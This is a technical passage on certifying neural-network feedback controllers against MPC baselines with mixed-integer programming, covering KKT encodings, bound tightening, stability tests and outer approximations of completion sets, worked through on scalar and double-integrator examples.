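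The infinity norm τ is the largest of these absolute values. One more binary per component selects which zᵢ equals τ, and the constraints τ ≥ zᵢ for all i ensure that the selected one is the largest. The verifier usually maximises the error, so without the selection to bound τ from above, the solver could raise it indefinitely. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values, so it needs no selection.

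### An MPC law as constraints

An MPC law is harder to encode because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem. With the planned inputs collected in a vector z, the problem has the form

minimise ½zᵀHz + (Cx + c)ᵀz subject to Fz ≤ Gx + g,

where H is positive definite, so each state has exactly one optimal plan. Equality constraints would add only linear equations. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterise the optimum. They use a slack sᵢ, the room left in constraint i, and a multiplier λᵢ, which measures how strongly that constraint holds the plan back:

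Hz + Cx + c + Fᵀλ = 0

s = Gx + g − Fz, s ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0

λᵢsᵢ = 0 for every i

Only the last condition, complementarity, is not linear. It requires that a constraint with room to spare exert no force. One binary per inequality replaces the product:

0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ Mβᵢ, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ M(1 − βᵢ).

Any point that satisfies these constraints is the optimal plan, so the solver no longer has to solve an inner minimisation problem. It can treat the MPC law like any other set of constraints and search over x at the same time.

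The scalar policy minimises u² + 4(1.5x + u)² over |u| ≤ 1. Setting the derivative to zero with multipliers λ₁ for u ≤ 1 and λ₂ for u ≥ −1 gives

10u + 12x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0.

When both multipliers are zero, u = −1.2x. When β₂ = 1, u = −1 and λ₂ = 12x − 10, which is nonnegative for x ≥ 5/6. Over |x| ≤ 4/3, the multipliers reach 6 and the slacks reach 2, so these are the smallest safe values of M. Setting M = 1 for the multipliers would impose λ₂ ≤ 1 and exclude every state above x = 11/12.

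The search also omits states where the MPC problem has no feasible plan, because the KKT conditions have no solution there. The exact encoding therefore assumes that the problem is feasible at every state in the domain. If the scalar encoding included the terminal set |x| ≤ 5/6 at horizon 1, it would cover only |x| ≤ 1.22.

The binaries can also be used to compute the policy's slopes. Fabiani and Goulart keep β fixed, shift the state by one unit along each axis, and solve the same linear equations again. They drop the sign conditions on the shifted slacks and multipliers, because the shifted state may lie outside the piece. The differences between the resulting inputs form the gain matrix of the active piece. For example, the scalar input is −0.6 at x = 0.5, and the same piece extended to x = 1.5 gives −1.8, so the slope is −1.2. Maximising a norm of the gain then gives the policy's Lipschitz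 constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in the state.

### Finding the constants

Interval arithmetic bounds a neuron's input with the least computation. It adds the lowest possible values of the terms in the weighted sum to get L and the highest to get U, then passes the bounds to the next layer. The bounds are always valid, but the method ignores that neurons depend on the same state. For the scalar policy over |x| ≤ 4/3, it combines y₁ between 0 and 2.6 with y₂ between 0 and 0.6 to get |u| ≤ 1.6, although y₁ = 2.6 and y₂ = 0 never occur together.

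Such errors compound, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the constants typically grow exponentially with depth. In the scalar loop, interval arithmetic multiplies the bound on |x| by 2.7 at every step, giving 3.6, 9.72 and 26.2 after one, two and three steps, while the true bounds are 1, 0.5 and 0.15.

Linear programs recover some of the lost dependence. The solver maximises and minimises each neuron's input subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. *DCEmbed* (2026) describes the usual order, layer by layer, so that each program can use the bounds already found. For the scalar loop, this recovers the true bounds. After two steps |x| is at most 0.5, so one neuron is always active and the other always inactive, and the third copy of the policy needs no binary variables. This method requires solving two linear programs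 per neuron, which, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), scales badly for deep and large networks.

The multipliers of an MPC law need different treatment because they are not computed forwards from the state. Schwan and colleagues maximise each slack and each multiplier over the KKT conditions without complementarity, again by linear programming. This can fail to give a finite bound even in the scalar example, because if λ₁ and λ₂ may both be positive, they can grow together without limit and still satisfy 10u + 12x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0.

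In that case, Schwan and colleagues restore complementarity with binaries and a provisional M, which turns each linear program into an auxiliary MILP, with two for every inequality. Each solves orders of magnitude faster than the verification problem, but together they can still take a long time, so Schwan and colleagues stop them at a time limit and use the best upper bound proved so far. This bound is safe because the true maximum cannot exceed it, though it might exceed the best solution found so far. If the provisional M is too small, the auxiliary programs will miss the same states as the main one.

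Some solvers also accept logical conditions directly, such as "if β = 0 then λ = 0", and choose how to formulate them. Schwan and colleagues provide a toolbox, *EPFL Verifier for Approximate Neural Networks and QPs*, that reads networks from PyTorch and quadratic programs from CVXPY and writes out the constraints automatically.

### Bound tightening over several time steps

Good constants matter most when copies of a policy are chained, because chaining makes even a shallow network deep. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured the effect in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, on a system with four states and two inputs. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, all imitating an MPC law with horizon 9. For each network they bounded the reachable states after four time steps in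 one random direction, with a limit of one hour per problem.

Besides interval arithmetic and linear programs, they tried CROWN, which passes linear functions of the earlier variables through the network instead of intervals. Its refinement α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of those functions by gradient descent. A layer-wise method solves a small optimisation problem for one layer at a time, starting from the previous layer's bounds. A partitioned encoding splits each neuron's weighted sum into groups with their own variables, which tightens the relaxation but enlarges the program. They also solved full MILPs for every neuron, which gives exact bounds. The table shows averages for the six-layer networks. The relaxation gap is the distance between the relaxed and the true optimum, and the solve times cover only the problems that every method finished.

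| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for bounds | Solve time | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| Layer-wise | 66,960% | 1.65 s | 809 s | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, four groups | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
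| Full MILPs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The exact bounds take longer to compute than the problem they speed up, but the verifier can reuse them. A polyhedral bound needs one solve per face, and on these averages the full MILPs take the least total time when there are four or more faces. For a single face, linear programs take less total time than the full MILPs. Linear programs give exact bounds for the scalar loop, but that loop is unusually easy. In an example that Sosnin and Tsay plot over three steps, only the full MILPs produce bounds that shrink as the controller drives the state towards its target, while all the other bounds grow exponentially.

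Tightening the network bounds helped much less when they compared a network with its MPC law over a single step. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds cut the average solve time from 1,238 to 885 seconds and raised the number of solved problems from 67 to 73. They attribute the smaller gain to the KKT constraints, which cause much of the difficulty and are unaffected by tighter network bounds. The stability tests against a baseline controller have the same structure, so a better encoding of the network alone is unlikely to make them fast.

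For the MPC part, Teichrib (2026), in *Neural Networks for Control*, solves an MILP for each inequality to check whether any feasible state makes it active. If none does, the verifier can fix the inequality's binary at 0 or delete the inequality. Together with shortcuts for saturated regions and symmetric control laws, this reduced the time to compute the MPC law's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 58 on average and 598 at best.

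### Maxout networks

A maxout neuron returns the largest of p affine functions a₁, …, a_p of its inputs. A ReLU neuron is the special case with p = 2 and one function equal to zero. Teichrib extends the exact encoding to these networks with one binary per function:

y ≥ aⱼ and y ≤ aⱼ + M(1 − βⱼ) for every j, with Σβⱼ = 1.

The binary variable that equals 1 forces y down to its aⱼ, and the lower limits on y ensure that this aⱼ is the largest. As with ReLU networks, additional constraints give the slope of the active piece, so the verifier can compute the largest error relative to an MPC law and the Lipschitz constant of that error.

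Maxout networks suit MPC because every continuous piecewise-affine function with one output is the difference of two convex ones, each of which is a maximum of affine functions. Two maxout neurons in one hidden layer are therefore enough if p is large enough. For example, the scalar policy is max(1, 1.2x) − max(0, 1.2x + 1). Teichrib constructed maxout networks that reproduce MPC laws exactly, and solving the MILPs confirmed that the error was zero. Using fewer neurons does not by itself reduce the computation needed for verification, since each neuron needs p binaries instead of one.

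### Smooth activations and nonlinear dynamics

Mixed-integer linear constraints cannot represent a curved function exactly. Once the binaries are fixed, the remaining constraints describe a polyhedron, and its projection onto x and u is also a polyhedron. The graph of an MILP-representable function is therefore a finite union of closed polyhedra. This rules out the tanh activation, a product of two states and, on a bounded domain, any policy with a jump. A quadratic cost can still appear in the objective of an MIQP.

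Schwan and colleagues note that MILP-representable functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed domain arbitrarily closely. For a proof, the constraints must also account for the approximation error. For example, four straight chords of equal width overestimate a drag term v² by at most 1/64 for speeds between 0 and 1, so the verifier can encode v² as the chord value minus an unknown d between 0 and 1/64. Eight chords reduce the maximum error to 1/256 but double the number of pieces. Teichrib treats nonlinear plants similarly, as piecewise-affine systems with a bounded disturbance that covers the difference. If the solver finds no failure for any admissible disturbance, the real system has none either, but a failure it does find may be an artefact of the approximation. Because a fixed error bound does not shrink to zero at the equilibrium, one can usually prove convergence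 only to a small set around it.

*Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) describes the activation functions, the MPC solution and the set of states with quadratic inequalities instead of binary variables. It then solves a semidefinite program to obtain an upper bound on the error between the network and the MPC law. This bound may exceed the true error, whereas an MILP solver using the exact encoding can close the gap between its bound and the true error, given enough time.

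## Testing whether the learned policy inherits stability from a baseline controller

Once mixed-integer constraints describe both the network and the MPC law, a solver can compare the two at every state in a set. Much of the MPC law's stability proof still applies if the network's control inputs are good enough. To check this, some tests measure how much the network's input increases the MPC objective, and others measure how far it is from the MPC input.

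### Reusing the optimal cost

Let J*(x) be the optimal MPC cost from state x, ℓ(x, u) the stage cost and V_f the terminal cost. J* falls at every step under the MPC law. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn prove in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that J* also falls under a learned policy π if three premises hold.

The terminal condition of ordinary MPC must hold, with a linear law Kx supplying the admissible input. In particular,

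V_f(Ax + BKx) − V_f(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, Kx).

The freely available copy of the paper omits the minus sign. Without it, the terminal cost could rise and the proof would fail. Designers usually take K and V_f from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for the same costs with no constraints and an infinite horizon. With this choice, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Every state x₀ in the set under study, X₀, must lie in the completion set Ω. A completion is any feasible plan from x₀ that starts with u₀ = π(x₀).

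Finally, some completion must be cheap enough. If J(x, u) is its cost, then for a fixed ε > 0

J(x, u) − J*(x₀) ≤ ℓ(x₀, u₀) − ε‖x₀‖².

The left side is the extra cost of letting the network choose the first input and then planning the remaining inputs. The right side is the cost of the current step minus a small margin.

Shifting the plan by one step and appending Kx_N, as in the proof for ordinary MPC, gives a feasible plan from the next state x₁. Its cost is at least J*(x₁), so

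J*(x₁) ≤ J(x, u) − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [V_f(x_{N+1}) − V_f(x_N) + ℓ(x_N, Kx_N)].

By the terminal premise, the bracket is at most zero. The cost condition bounds the rest and gives

J*(x₁) ≤ J*(x₀) − ε‖x₀‖².

Without the margin ε, the argument would show only that the cost never rises, and a trajectory could circle forever at constant cost.

The theorem then states that convergence holds on a sublevel set of J* contained in X₀. It also requires π to be continuous and to output zero at the equilibrium. The proof does not require π to resemble the MPC law, but a policy that differs greatly from it is less likely to pass the test.

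### The test on the scalar example

One possible baseline for the scalar policy −sat(1.2x) has horizon 1, stage cost x² + u², terminal cost 8x²/3 and terminal set |x| ≤ 1. Unlike the baseline in the introduction, this one does not reproduce the policy exactly. With terminal gain K = −1, the state halves at each step, so the terminal cost falls by 2x². This equals the stage cost x² + (−x)², so the terminal premise holds.

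The baseline minimises x² + u² + (8/3)(1.5x + u)², which gives u = −(12/11)x, clipped to the input limits. The baseline is feasible for |x| ≤ 4/3. The learned policy reacts slightly more strongly near zero and saturates at |x| = 5/6 instead of 11/12.

| Size of x | Extra cost of the learned input | Stage cost |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5/6 | 0.044x² | 2.44x² |
| 5/6 to 11/12 | at most 0.030 | x² + 1 |
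| 11/12 to 4/3 | 0 | x² + 1 |

The condition therefore holds on the interval |x| ≤ 4/3 for any ε up to 25/16. At the end point 4/3, the next state is 1, and J* falls from 49/9 to 8/3. The set where J* is at most 49/9 is |x| ≤ 4/3, so the theorem certifies this entire interval, although the true stability region extends to 2.

### Testing the decrease directly

Instead of looking for a cheap completion, the verifier can evaluate J* at both states and check

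J*(Ax + Bπ(x)) − J*(x) ≤ −ε‖x‖².

This direct test is less strict than the completion test, because the shifted plan in the proof may cost more than the best plan from the next state. The difference between the tests can be small. If the scalar policy is u = −kx near zero, the loop converges for k between 0.5 and 2.5, and the direct test passes for exactly those gains. The completion test passes for k between 0.506 and 2.494. Both tests therefore accept gains far from the baseline's 12/11.

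The direct test also covers some states that have no completion. For example, the earlier network that levels off at ±0.95 moves the state from x = 4/3 to 1.05. This is just outside the terminal set, so a one-step plan with that first input is infeasible. The completion test reaches only |x| ≤ 1.3, but the direct test reaches 4/3 because 1.05 is a feasible starting state for the baseline.

A longer horizon moves both limits outwards. In the scalar example, J* is symmetric and grows with |x|, so the direct test passes wherever the policy reduces |x| and the baseline is feasible. At horizon 10, the original policy passes the test up to |x| = 1.98.

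However, the direct program does not limit π(x) itself. The unclipped policy u = −1.5x would pass on |x| ≤ 4/3 even though it produces inputs of magnitude up to 2. An engineer who uses this test must clip the network's output or check the input limits separately. The completion test includes those limits because π(x) is part of the plan.

### From a nested problem to one program

The completion test asks for the state at which even the best completion comes closest to violating the condition. Schwan and colleagues write this as a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one among its constraints:

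minimise J(x̃, ũ) + ℓ(x₀, u₀) − J(x, u) − ε‖x₀‖²

over states x₀ in X₀ and feasible plans (x̃, ũ) from x₀, where (x, u) is the cheapest feasible plan from x₀ with u₀ = π(x₀).

The policy passes if the minimum is not negative. The plan (x̃, ũ) represents the baseline and needs no optimality conditions, since minimising the objective already lowers its cost to J*(x₀). The cost of the completion (x, u) has a minus sign, so without further constraints the minimisation would select the completion with the highest cost and produce false failures. The KKT conditions prevent this by forcing the completion to be optimal. The direct test has the same structure, except that its inner problem starts from the next state.

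The standard approach in robust optimisation is to replace the inner problem with its dual, which would avoid the binary variables in the KKT conditions. But the dual variables would then multiply the state in the objective, and they generally have no upper bound. Schwan and colleagues found the KKT version easier to solve and suspect this is because its objective contains only bounded quantities.

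The result is an indefinite MIQP, meaning that the objective curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, because it subtracts one quadratic cost from another. Even with every binary variable fixed, the remaining problem may have several local minima, so the solver must also split the ranges of continuous variables, which is called spatial branching. Gurobi, the commercial solver that Schwan and colleagues used, does this after rewriting the quadratic terms as products of variables.

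In the scalar example no inputs remain to be planned after the first, so the program is short:

minimise x² + ũ² + (8/3)(1.5x + ũ)² − (8/3)(1.5x + u)² − εx²,

where u obeys the two-neuron encoding, and both u and ũ satisfy the input limits and lead to the terminal set. At x = 0 the objective is zero, so the minimum can never be positive. The same is true of every policy with π(0) = 0. The solver therefore cannot stop early and has to raise its lower bound all the way to zero.

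### States that the program leaves out

If a state has no completion, the original condition fails there. The rewritten program does not detect this failure because it excludes the state from the search, just as infeasible states are excluded when the KKT conditions encode the MPC law.

Suppose the engineer sets X₀ to the full range |x| ≤ 10 in the scalar example. The solver searches only |x| ≤ 4/3, finds no violation and returns a pass. Yet from x = 3 the state goes to 3.5, then 4.25, and never returns. A pass of the completion program therefore establishes the decrease only on the part of X₀ inside Ω. A pass of the direct program establishes it only where the baseline is feasible both before and after the step.

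The verifier therefore has to check separately that every state in X₀ has a completion. The pairs (x, u) from which a feasible plan can start form a polyhedron. For each of its faces, an MILP can maximise the amount by which (x, π(x)) violates that face's inequality as x ranges over X₀. In the scalar example, the inequality that matters is 1.5x + u ≤ 1. The largest value of the left side over |x| ≤ 4/3 is 1, so every state in that range has a completion. Over |x| ≤ 10 the largest value is 14, so some states have none.

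### Treating the error as a disturbance

A verifier can also ignore costs and compare inputs. If e(x) is the learned input minus the baseline input, the loop is

x⁺ = Ax + Bπ_MPC(x) + Be(x).

The network then behaves like the baseline with a disturbance on its input. If the baseline tolerates every disturbance up to size δ, and the error never exceeds δ, the baseline's stability guarantee also holds for the network.

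Tube MPC is a baseline with this tolerance. It plans a nominal trajectory z as if there were no disturbance, and adds the feedback K(x − z) to keep the real state near the plan. This feedback keeps the difference x − z in a set E, the cross-section of the tube, however the disturbance varies. The planner tightens its state and input constraints to leave room for E. Because the disturbance may persist, the state is guaranteed to converge only to E, not to zero. The theorem of Schwan and colleagues therefore uses a policy that applies the network outside E and switches to Kx inside it. Under Kx, the network's error no longer enters the loop, and the state converges to zero.

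The test needs only the largest difference between the network and the tube MPC law, which an MILP can compute without an indefinite objective. The certified set is the feasible set of the tube MPC, so there is no need to fit a sublevel set inside it.

The error must be measured against the tube MPC law. In the scalar example, the largest error against the nominal MPC is 1/11, or about 0.091, at x = 5/6, but the policy still fails the test against a tube MPC with δ = 0.1. With K = −1, the set E is |x| ≤ 2δ, and the planner may use inputs only up to 1 − 2δ. This changes the law, which at x = 5/6 now gives −0.891 where the network gives −1, an error of 0.109. In general the error is (1 + 2δ)/11, so the policy passes only if δ ≥ 1/9. At δ = 1/9, the feasible set at horizon 1 is |x| ≤ 1.26, compared with |x| ≤ 1.33 for the nominal MPC.

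The theorem as stated also allows the error to equal δ, and in that case the switch may never happen. Suppose the scalar policy differs from the tube MPC law by exactly δ in the outward direction at every state above 2δ. The state then approaches 2δ from above but never enters E. In this example, any error limit below δ ensures that the switch happens.

### Error and Lipschitz constant

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* derives a similar guarantee from ordinary MPC, which tolerates some disturbances even though it isn't designed to. Fabiani and Goulart treat states far from the equilibrium separately from states near it.

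Far from the equilibrium, they use the optimal cost. Under the MPC law J* shrinks at each step by at least a factor q < 1. An input error of at most ē moves the next state by at most s·ē, where s depends on the matrix B, and raises the cost by at most L·s·ē, where L is the Lipschitz constant of J*. Hence

J*(x⁺) ≤ qJ*(x) + L·s·ē.

The cost keeps falling while it is above L·s·ē/(1 − q). Trajectories that start in the largest admissible sublevel set, J* ≤ c, therefore enter a smaller one, J* ≤ b, and remain there. Since b must be less than c, the largest tolerable error, ζ, is at most (1 − q)c/(sL). The paper's formula replaces the 1 with a tuning parameter ρ < 1. A smaller ρ guarantees faster convergence but allows less error.

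This proves convergence only to a neighbourhood, since a constant error would keep pushing the state away from zero. Near the equilibrium, the error must therefore shrink with the state. There the MPC law is linear, and k steps of its loop multiply the state by at most Mλᵏ, with λ < 1. If the error is zero at the equilibrium and has Lipschitz constant Λ, its size is at most Λ‖x‖. The state converges to zero if

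Λ < −λ ln λ/(sM),

a limit they call ϑ. If the neighbourhood J* ≤ b lies in the region where the MPC law is linear, the two parts together prove exponential convergence from every state with J* ≤ c. Two MILPs compute ē and Λ exactly.

The scalar policy passes the first part, with an error of 0.091 against a limit of 0.260, and reaches the neighbourhood |x| ≤ 0.849. It fails the Lipschitz test on this set. Between 5/6 and 0.849, the network has saturated but the MPC law has not, so their difference has slope 12/11, well above the limit of 0.366.

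This failure comes from the way the test measures the error. The proof uses only the bound ‖e(x)‖ ≤ Λ‖x‖, and in the scalar example the ratio |e(x)|/|x| never exceeds 0.109. An MILP could check that bound directly by maximising ‖e(x)‖ − Λ‖x‖, and the policy would pass. The limit is also lower than necessary because the proof replaces a product with a larger exponential. Without that step, the limit would be (1 − λ)/(sM), or 0.591 here.

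The same example contradicts Fabiani and Goulart's remark that a network that meets the Lipschitz condition still meets it after its output is clipped to the input limits. Without clipping, the error of −1.2x has slope 0.109 everywhere in the linear region, and clipping raises it to 12/11. The convergence proof still holds, because clipping can only bring the network's output closer to the MPC input, which already lies within the limits.

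Fabiani and Goulart tried the method on six configurations of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables. They trained each network on 20,000 samples. All six networks met the error condition, with errors between 0.002 and 0.283 against limits between 0.47 and 1.78. Four also met the Lipschitz condition. The other two had Lipschitz constants of 1.49 and 0.8, against limits of 0.14 and 0.1, but still performed well in simulations from 1,000 starting states, with an average cost within about 0.001% of the MPC law's. The MILPs compute the errors and Lipschitz constants exactly, but the limits are less rigorous because Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and L numerically.

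### The double-integrator comparison

Schwan and colleagues compared the error-based conditions with their direct test on the double integrator, the cart model from the discussion of constraints. Unlike springs and dampers, it does not return to rest without control. Position and velocity must stay within ±10 and the input within ±1. The baseline MPC has a horizon of 10, with weights of 1 on each state and 0.1 on the input. They trained networks with different numbers of hidden layers and neurons on 1,000 samples each, drawn uniformly from the feasible set.

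The largest sublevel set of J* within the state limits was J* ≤ 180, and the largest within the terminal set was J* ≤ 1.1. These levels gave the following limits.

| Test | What it proves | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error below 0.1673 | convergence to a neighbourhood | sufficiently large ones |
| Worst-case error below 0.0010 and Lipschitz constant of the error below 0.0436 | exponential convergence to zero | none |
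| Direct decrease of J* | asymptotic stability | most, including very small ones |

The Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude above the limit. A network can closely match the values of the MPC law but have very different slopes between the training samples, and Schwan and colleagues note that this mismatch in slopes is worse when the network has more parameters than it needs. The direct test verified even some networks with errors above 0.1673, for which Fabiani and Goulart's method could not prove convergence to a neighbourhood.

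The direct test failed for networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. Schwan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and expect more careful training to fix it, but they do not report a retrained network that passes. Failing the test means only that J* does not decrease by the required amount at some state, so these loops may still be stable.

Part of the gap between the methods comes from a loose constant. The limit of 0.0010 is 0.1673 scaled by 1.1/180, so it uses the steepest slope of J* on the large set even for the small one. A quadratic cost would be about 13 times less steep on the small set, which would raise the limit to about 0.013, but these networks would still not meet the Lipschitz condition.

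### Zero output at the equilibrium

These proofs of convergence to a point all rely on the zero-output condition, which training almost never satisfies by itself. The earlier policy u = −1.2x + 0.07 fails the completion test, with a minimum of −0.014 at x = 0.023. The test fails only for x between about −0.054 and 0.101, and the decrease condition holds at all other states up to 4/3. A verifier who excludes |x| ≤ 0.101 from the search can therefore still prove that the state enters that interval and stays there.

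An engineer who needs convergence to zero can switch to a linear law near the equilibrium, as in the tube MPC theorem, or correct the network. Subtracting π(0) from the output restores the equilibrium but leaves the slope unchanged. Karg and Lucia correct both by finding the smallest change to the last layer's weights and biases, measured by the sum of squares, that makes the network equal to the LQR law in the linear region around the equilibrium. This correction doesn't move the boundaries between the network's regions, because they depend only on the hidden layers. The optimization problem is convex, and the network needs no retraining. A solution exists only if the active neurons near the equilibrium carry enough information about the state. If none were active, for instance, no choice of last-layer weights could make the output depend on the state.

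In the paper's example, a network with ten neurons needed a total squared change to its weights of only 0.00055. The trajectories before and after the correction look almost the same, but only the corrected network drives the state to the equilibrium. Since the new weights also apply far from the equilibrium, the stability tests should use the corrected network.

Karg and Lucia also point out that a network without biases always outputs zero when its input is zero. But without biases, the boundaries of all first-layer neurons pass through the origin, so in general no single linear piece surrounds it, and an eigenvalue check on one piece does not prove stability.

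Schwan and colleagues describe no such correction for the double-integrator networks. At x = 0, the objective of the direct test is −J*(Bπ(0)), which is negative unless π(0) is zero. If the trained networks had a small nonzero output there, their passing the test depended on the solver's numerical tolerance.

### When a failure says little about the policy

A large error shows that the policy differs from the baseline, which may be only one of many stabilising controllers. The scalar policy −sat(2x) converges from every state between −2 and 2, as does −sat(1.2x). The largest error of −sat(2x) against the baseline is 0.455, above the limit of 0.260, so it fails the error condition, but it passes both cost-based tests on |x| ≤ 4/3.

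The cost-based tests can also reject a stable policy. One example is u = −2x − max(0, x) near zero. A positive state x moves to −1.5x and then to 0.75x, so the loop converges. But J* takes the same value at x and −x, so it rises when x moves to −1.5x. A Lyapunov function equal to 3x² for positive states and x² for negative ones does decrease at every step.

An engineer whose policy fails the test has several options. One is to train the policy to imitate the baseline more closely. The MILP that computes the worst-case error also returns the state where it occurs, and Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data. If the policy already works well in simulation, it may be better to change the baseline. The MPC in the test need not be the one the network learned from, and different weights or a longer horizon give a different J*, which may decrease where the old one did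 not. Teichrib also develops methods based on reachable sets, which need no stabilising baseline.

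## The outer approximation

The completion test cannot prove that the baseline cost falls at any state outside the completion set Ω, so no region it certifies can extend beyond Ω. But Ω is awkward to use directly, because it is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) on each affine piece of the policy, and a network can have a huge number of pieces. Schwan and colleagues enclose all these polytopes in one polyhedron, whose number of faces the engineer chooses in advance.

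### One program per face

A flat face has a direction and a position. The engineer fixes the directions first, as the rows of a matrix C, and a solver then finds how far Ω extends in each direction:

cᵢ = max Cᵢx₀ over all x₀ in Ω.

This maximum, as a function of the direction, is the support function of Ω. Every state in Ω satisfies Cᵢx ≤ cᵢ, so Ω lies in that half-space. The intersection of the half-spaces is the outer approximation

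Ω̄ = {x : Cx ≤ c}.

With state limits X, input limits U and terminal set X_f, the program for row i is

maximise Cᵢx₀

subject to xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, xₖ ∈ X and uₖ ∈ U for k = 0, …, N − 1,

x_N ∈ X_f,

(x₀, u₀, z, β) ∈ P, with every entry of β equal to 0 or 1.

The variables are the planned states x₀, …, x_N, the planned inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1}, and the auxiliary variables z and β from the policy's encoding P. The last line forces u₀ to equal π(x₀), while the later inputs are free. Because the objective ignores the cost of the plan, the plan only has to be feasible, and the program needs no optimality conditions. A longer horizon adds continuous variables but no binaries. An earlier version of *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* included the KKT conditions in its outer-bound program, which added one binary per inequality without changing the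 maximum.

Ω̄ is the smallest polyhedron with these face directions that contains Ω. Each cᵢ is the maximum of Cᵢx over Ω, which exists because Ω is closed and bounded. If {x : Cx ≤ d} also contains Ω, then Cᵢx ≤ dᵢ at every state in Ω, including the state where Cᵢx reaches cᵢ. Hence cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every row, and Ω̄ lies inside the other polyhedron.

In the scalar example, with terminal set |x| ≤ 1 and a horizon of one step, the baseline's program for the right-hand face maximises x₀ subject to 1.5x₀ + u₀ ≤ 1 and u₀ = −sat(1.2x₀). The maximum is 4/3. By symmetry the other face is at −4/3, and Ω̄ equals Ω.

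### Choosing the faces

The simplest choice is a box, which requires solving two programs per state variable, one for each end of its range. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses the same fixed directions to enclose the states a system can reach one step later. A box does not capture links between the variables, which are often strong in control problems.

The cart from the discussion of constraints shows how loose a box can be. Its position p and velocity v must both stay within ±10, and its next position is p + v. Under the policy u = −sat(0.2p + 0.9v), the states from which the cart respects these limits now and one step later form the hexagon |p| ≤ 10, |v| ≤ 10, |p + v| ≤ 10, with area 300. The four programs for a box all return 10, because the hexagon contains the states (10, 0) and (0, 10) and their mirror images. The box therefore has area 400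 and excludes none of the states within the limits. Two more programs, in the directions p + v and −p − v, recover the hexagon exactly.

Guessing the right directions is harder for Ω. One option is to reuse the face directions of the baseline's feasible set, if the engineer has them. Since Ω lies inside the feasible set, the resulting polyhedron cannot be larger than that set. Another option is to add the sum and difference of every pair of variables to the box's directions. This gives 2n² faces for n state variables, or 8 for two variables and 72 for six. The programs are independent and can run in parallel.

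Extra faces bring diminishing returns. A square drawn around a disc has 27% more area than the disc, a shape with eight evenly spaced faces has 5% more, and one with sixteen has 1% more. As the engineer adds directions, Ω̄ shrinks towards its limit, the convex hull of Ω, which is the smallest convex set that contains Ω.

### Gaps that a convex set cannot show

Ω can have gaps even in one dimension. Suppose the state of the scalar system must not fall below −0.2, and the policy is −sat(2.2x), which overshoots zero. The baseline keeps its one-step horizon, but its terminal set is now −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1. From x = 0.35 the policy takes the state to −0.245, which violates the limit, so 0.35 has no completion. From 0.2 the overshoot is small enough to stay within the limit. From 0.9 the input saturates and takes the state to 0.35, which is allowed. The completion set therefore consists of two intervals,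 from −0.2 to 0.286 and from 0.533 to 1.333.

Any convex set that contains both parts also contains the gap between them. Ω̄ is the whole interval from −0.2 to 1.333, and about a sixth of its states break the limit at the next step. To expose the gap, the engineer can split the state space at 0.4, solve the programs separately on each side, and take the union of the results. This doubles the number of programs, and finding the gaps in a space of several dimensions may take many splits.

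### Stopping the solver early

If time runs out before the solver finds cᵢ, the engineer should place the face at the upper bound proved so far, just as for the big-M constants. The half-space then still contains all of Ω, although it may be larger than necessary. A face placed at the best solution found so far could cut off part of Ω.

The network that levels off at ±0.95 shows the difference between the upper bound and the best solution found. With the original state limits and a horizon of one step, its completion set is |x| ≤ 1.3. If the encoding uses constants for the full range |x| ≤ 10, the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/3, and branching then lowers it to 1.3. If the solver stops before branching, the first bound still proves that Ω lies within |x| ≤ 4/3. But if the best solution by then were x = 1.1, a face placed there would wrongly exclude the states between 1.1 and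 1.3.

The value 4/3 is also the limit of the baseline's feasible set. The first relaxation never gives a looser bound in the chosen direction than the feasible set does, because it keeps every constraint on the plan. The solver therefore returns a usable bound even if it makes no progress on the network, but that bound may give no information about the learned policy.

For this reason, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) report only proved bounds in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They limited each solver call to 900 seconds, and an older MILP method often ran out of time on their vehicle and aircraft models. Its boxes were still valid but had 11 to 15 times the volume of boxes from a simpler encoding of the dynamics. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difference in volume partly to the time limit.

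### What a state outside Ω̄ means

If a state is outside Ω̄, no completion test with the same baseline, horizon and terminal set can certify it. The state may still converge, and a test with a different baseline may certify it.

In the scalar example, Ω is |x| ≤ 2 − (2/3)ᴺ. It reaches 1.333 at horizon 1 and 1.983 at horizon 10, while the true region of attraction extends to 2. At horizon 1, a third of the positive states that converge are outside Ω̄, so an engineer who treated every state outside Ω̄ as dangerous would restrict the controller unnecessarily.

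States inside Ω̄ are not necessarily safe either, because Ω can contain states from which an imperfect imitation diverges. So Ω̄ is an outer bound on what one method can prove, but it is neither an outer nor an inner bound on the region of attraction.

Ω̄ also does not limit what the direct test can prove, since that test covers some states that have no completion. The direct test matches the set of states where the baseline is feasible both before and after the learned policy's step. An MILP can bound this set in the same way, with one plan from x₀ and a separate plan from Ax₀ + Bπ(x₀).

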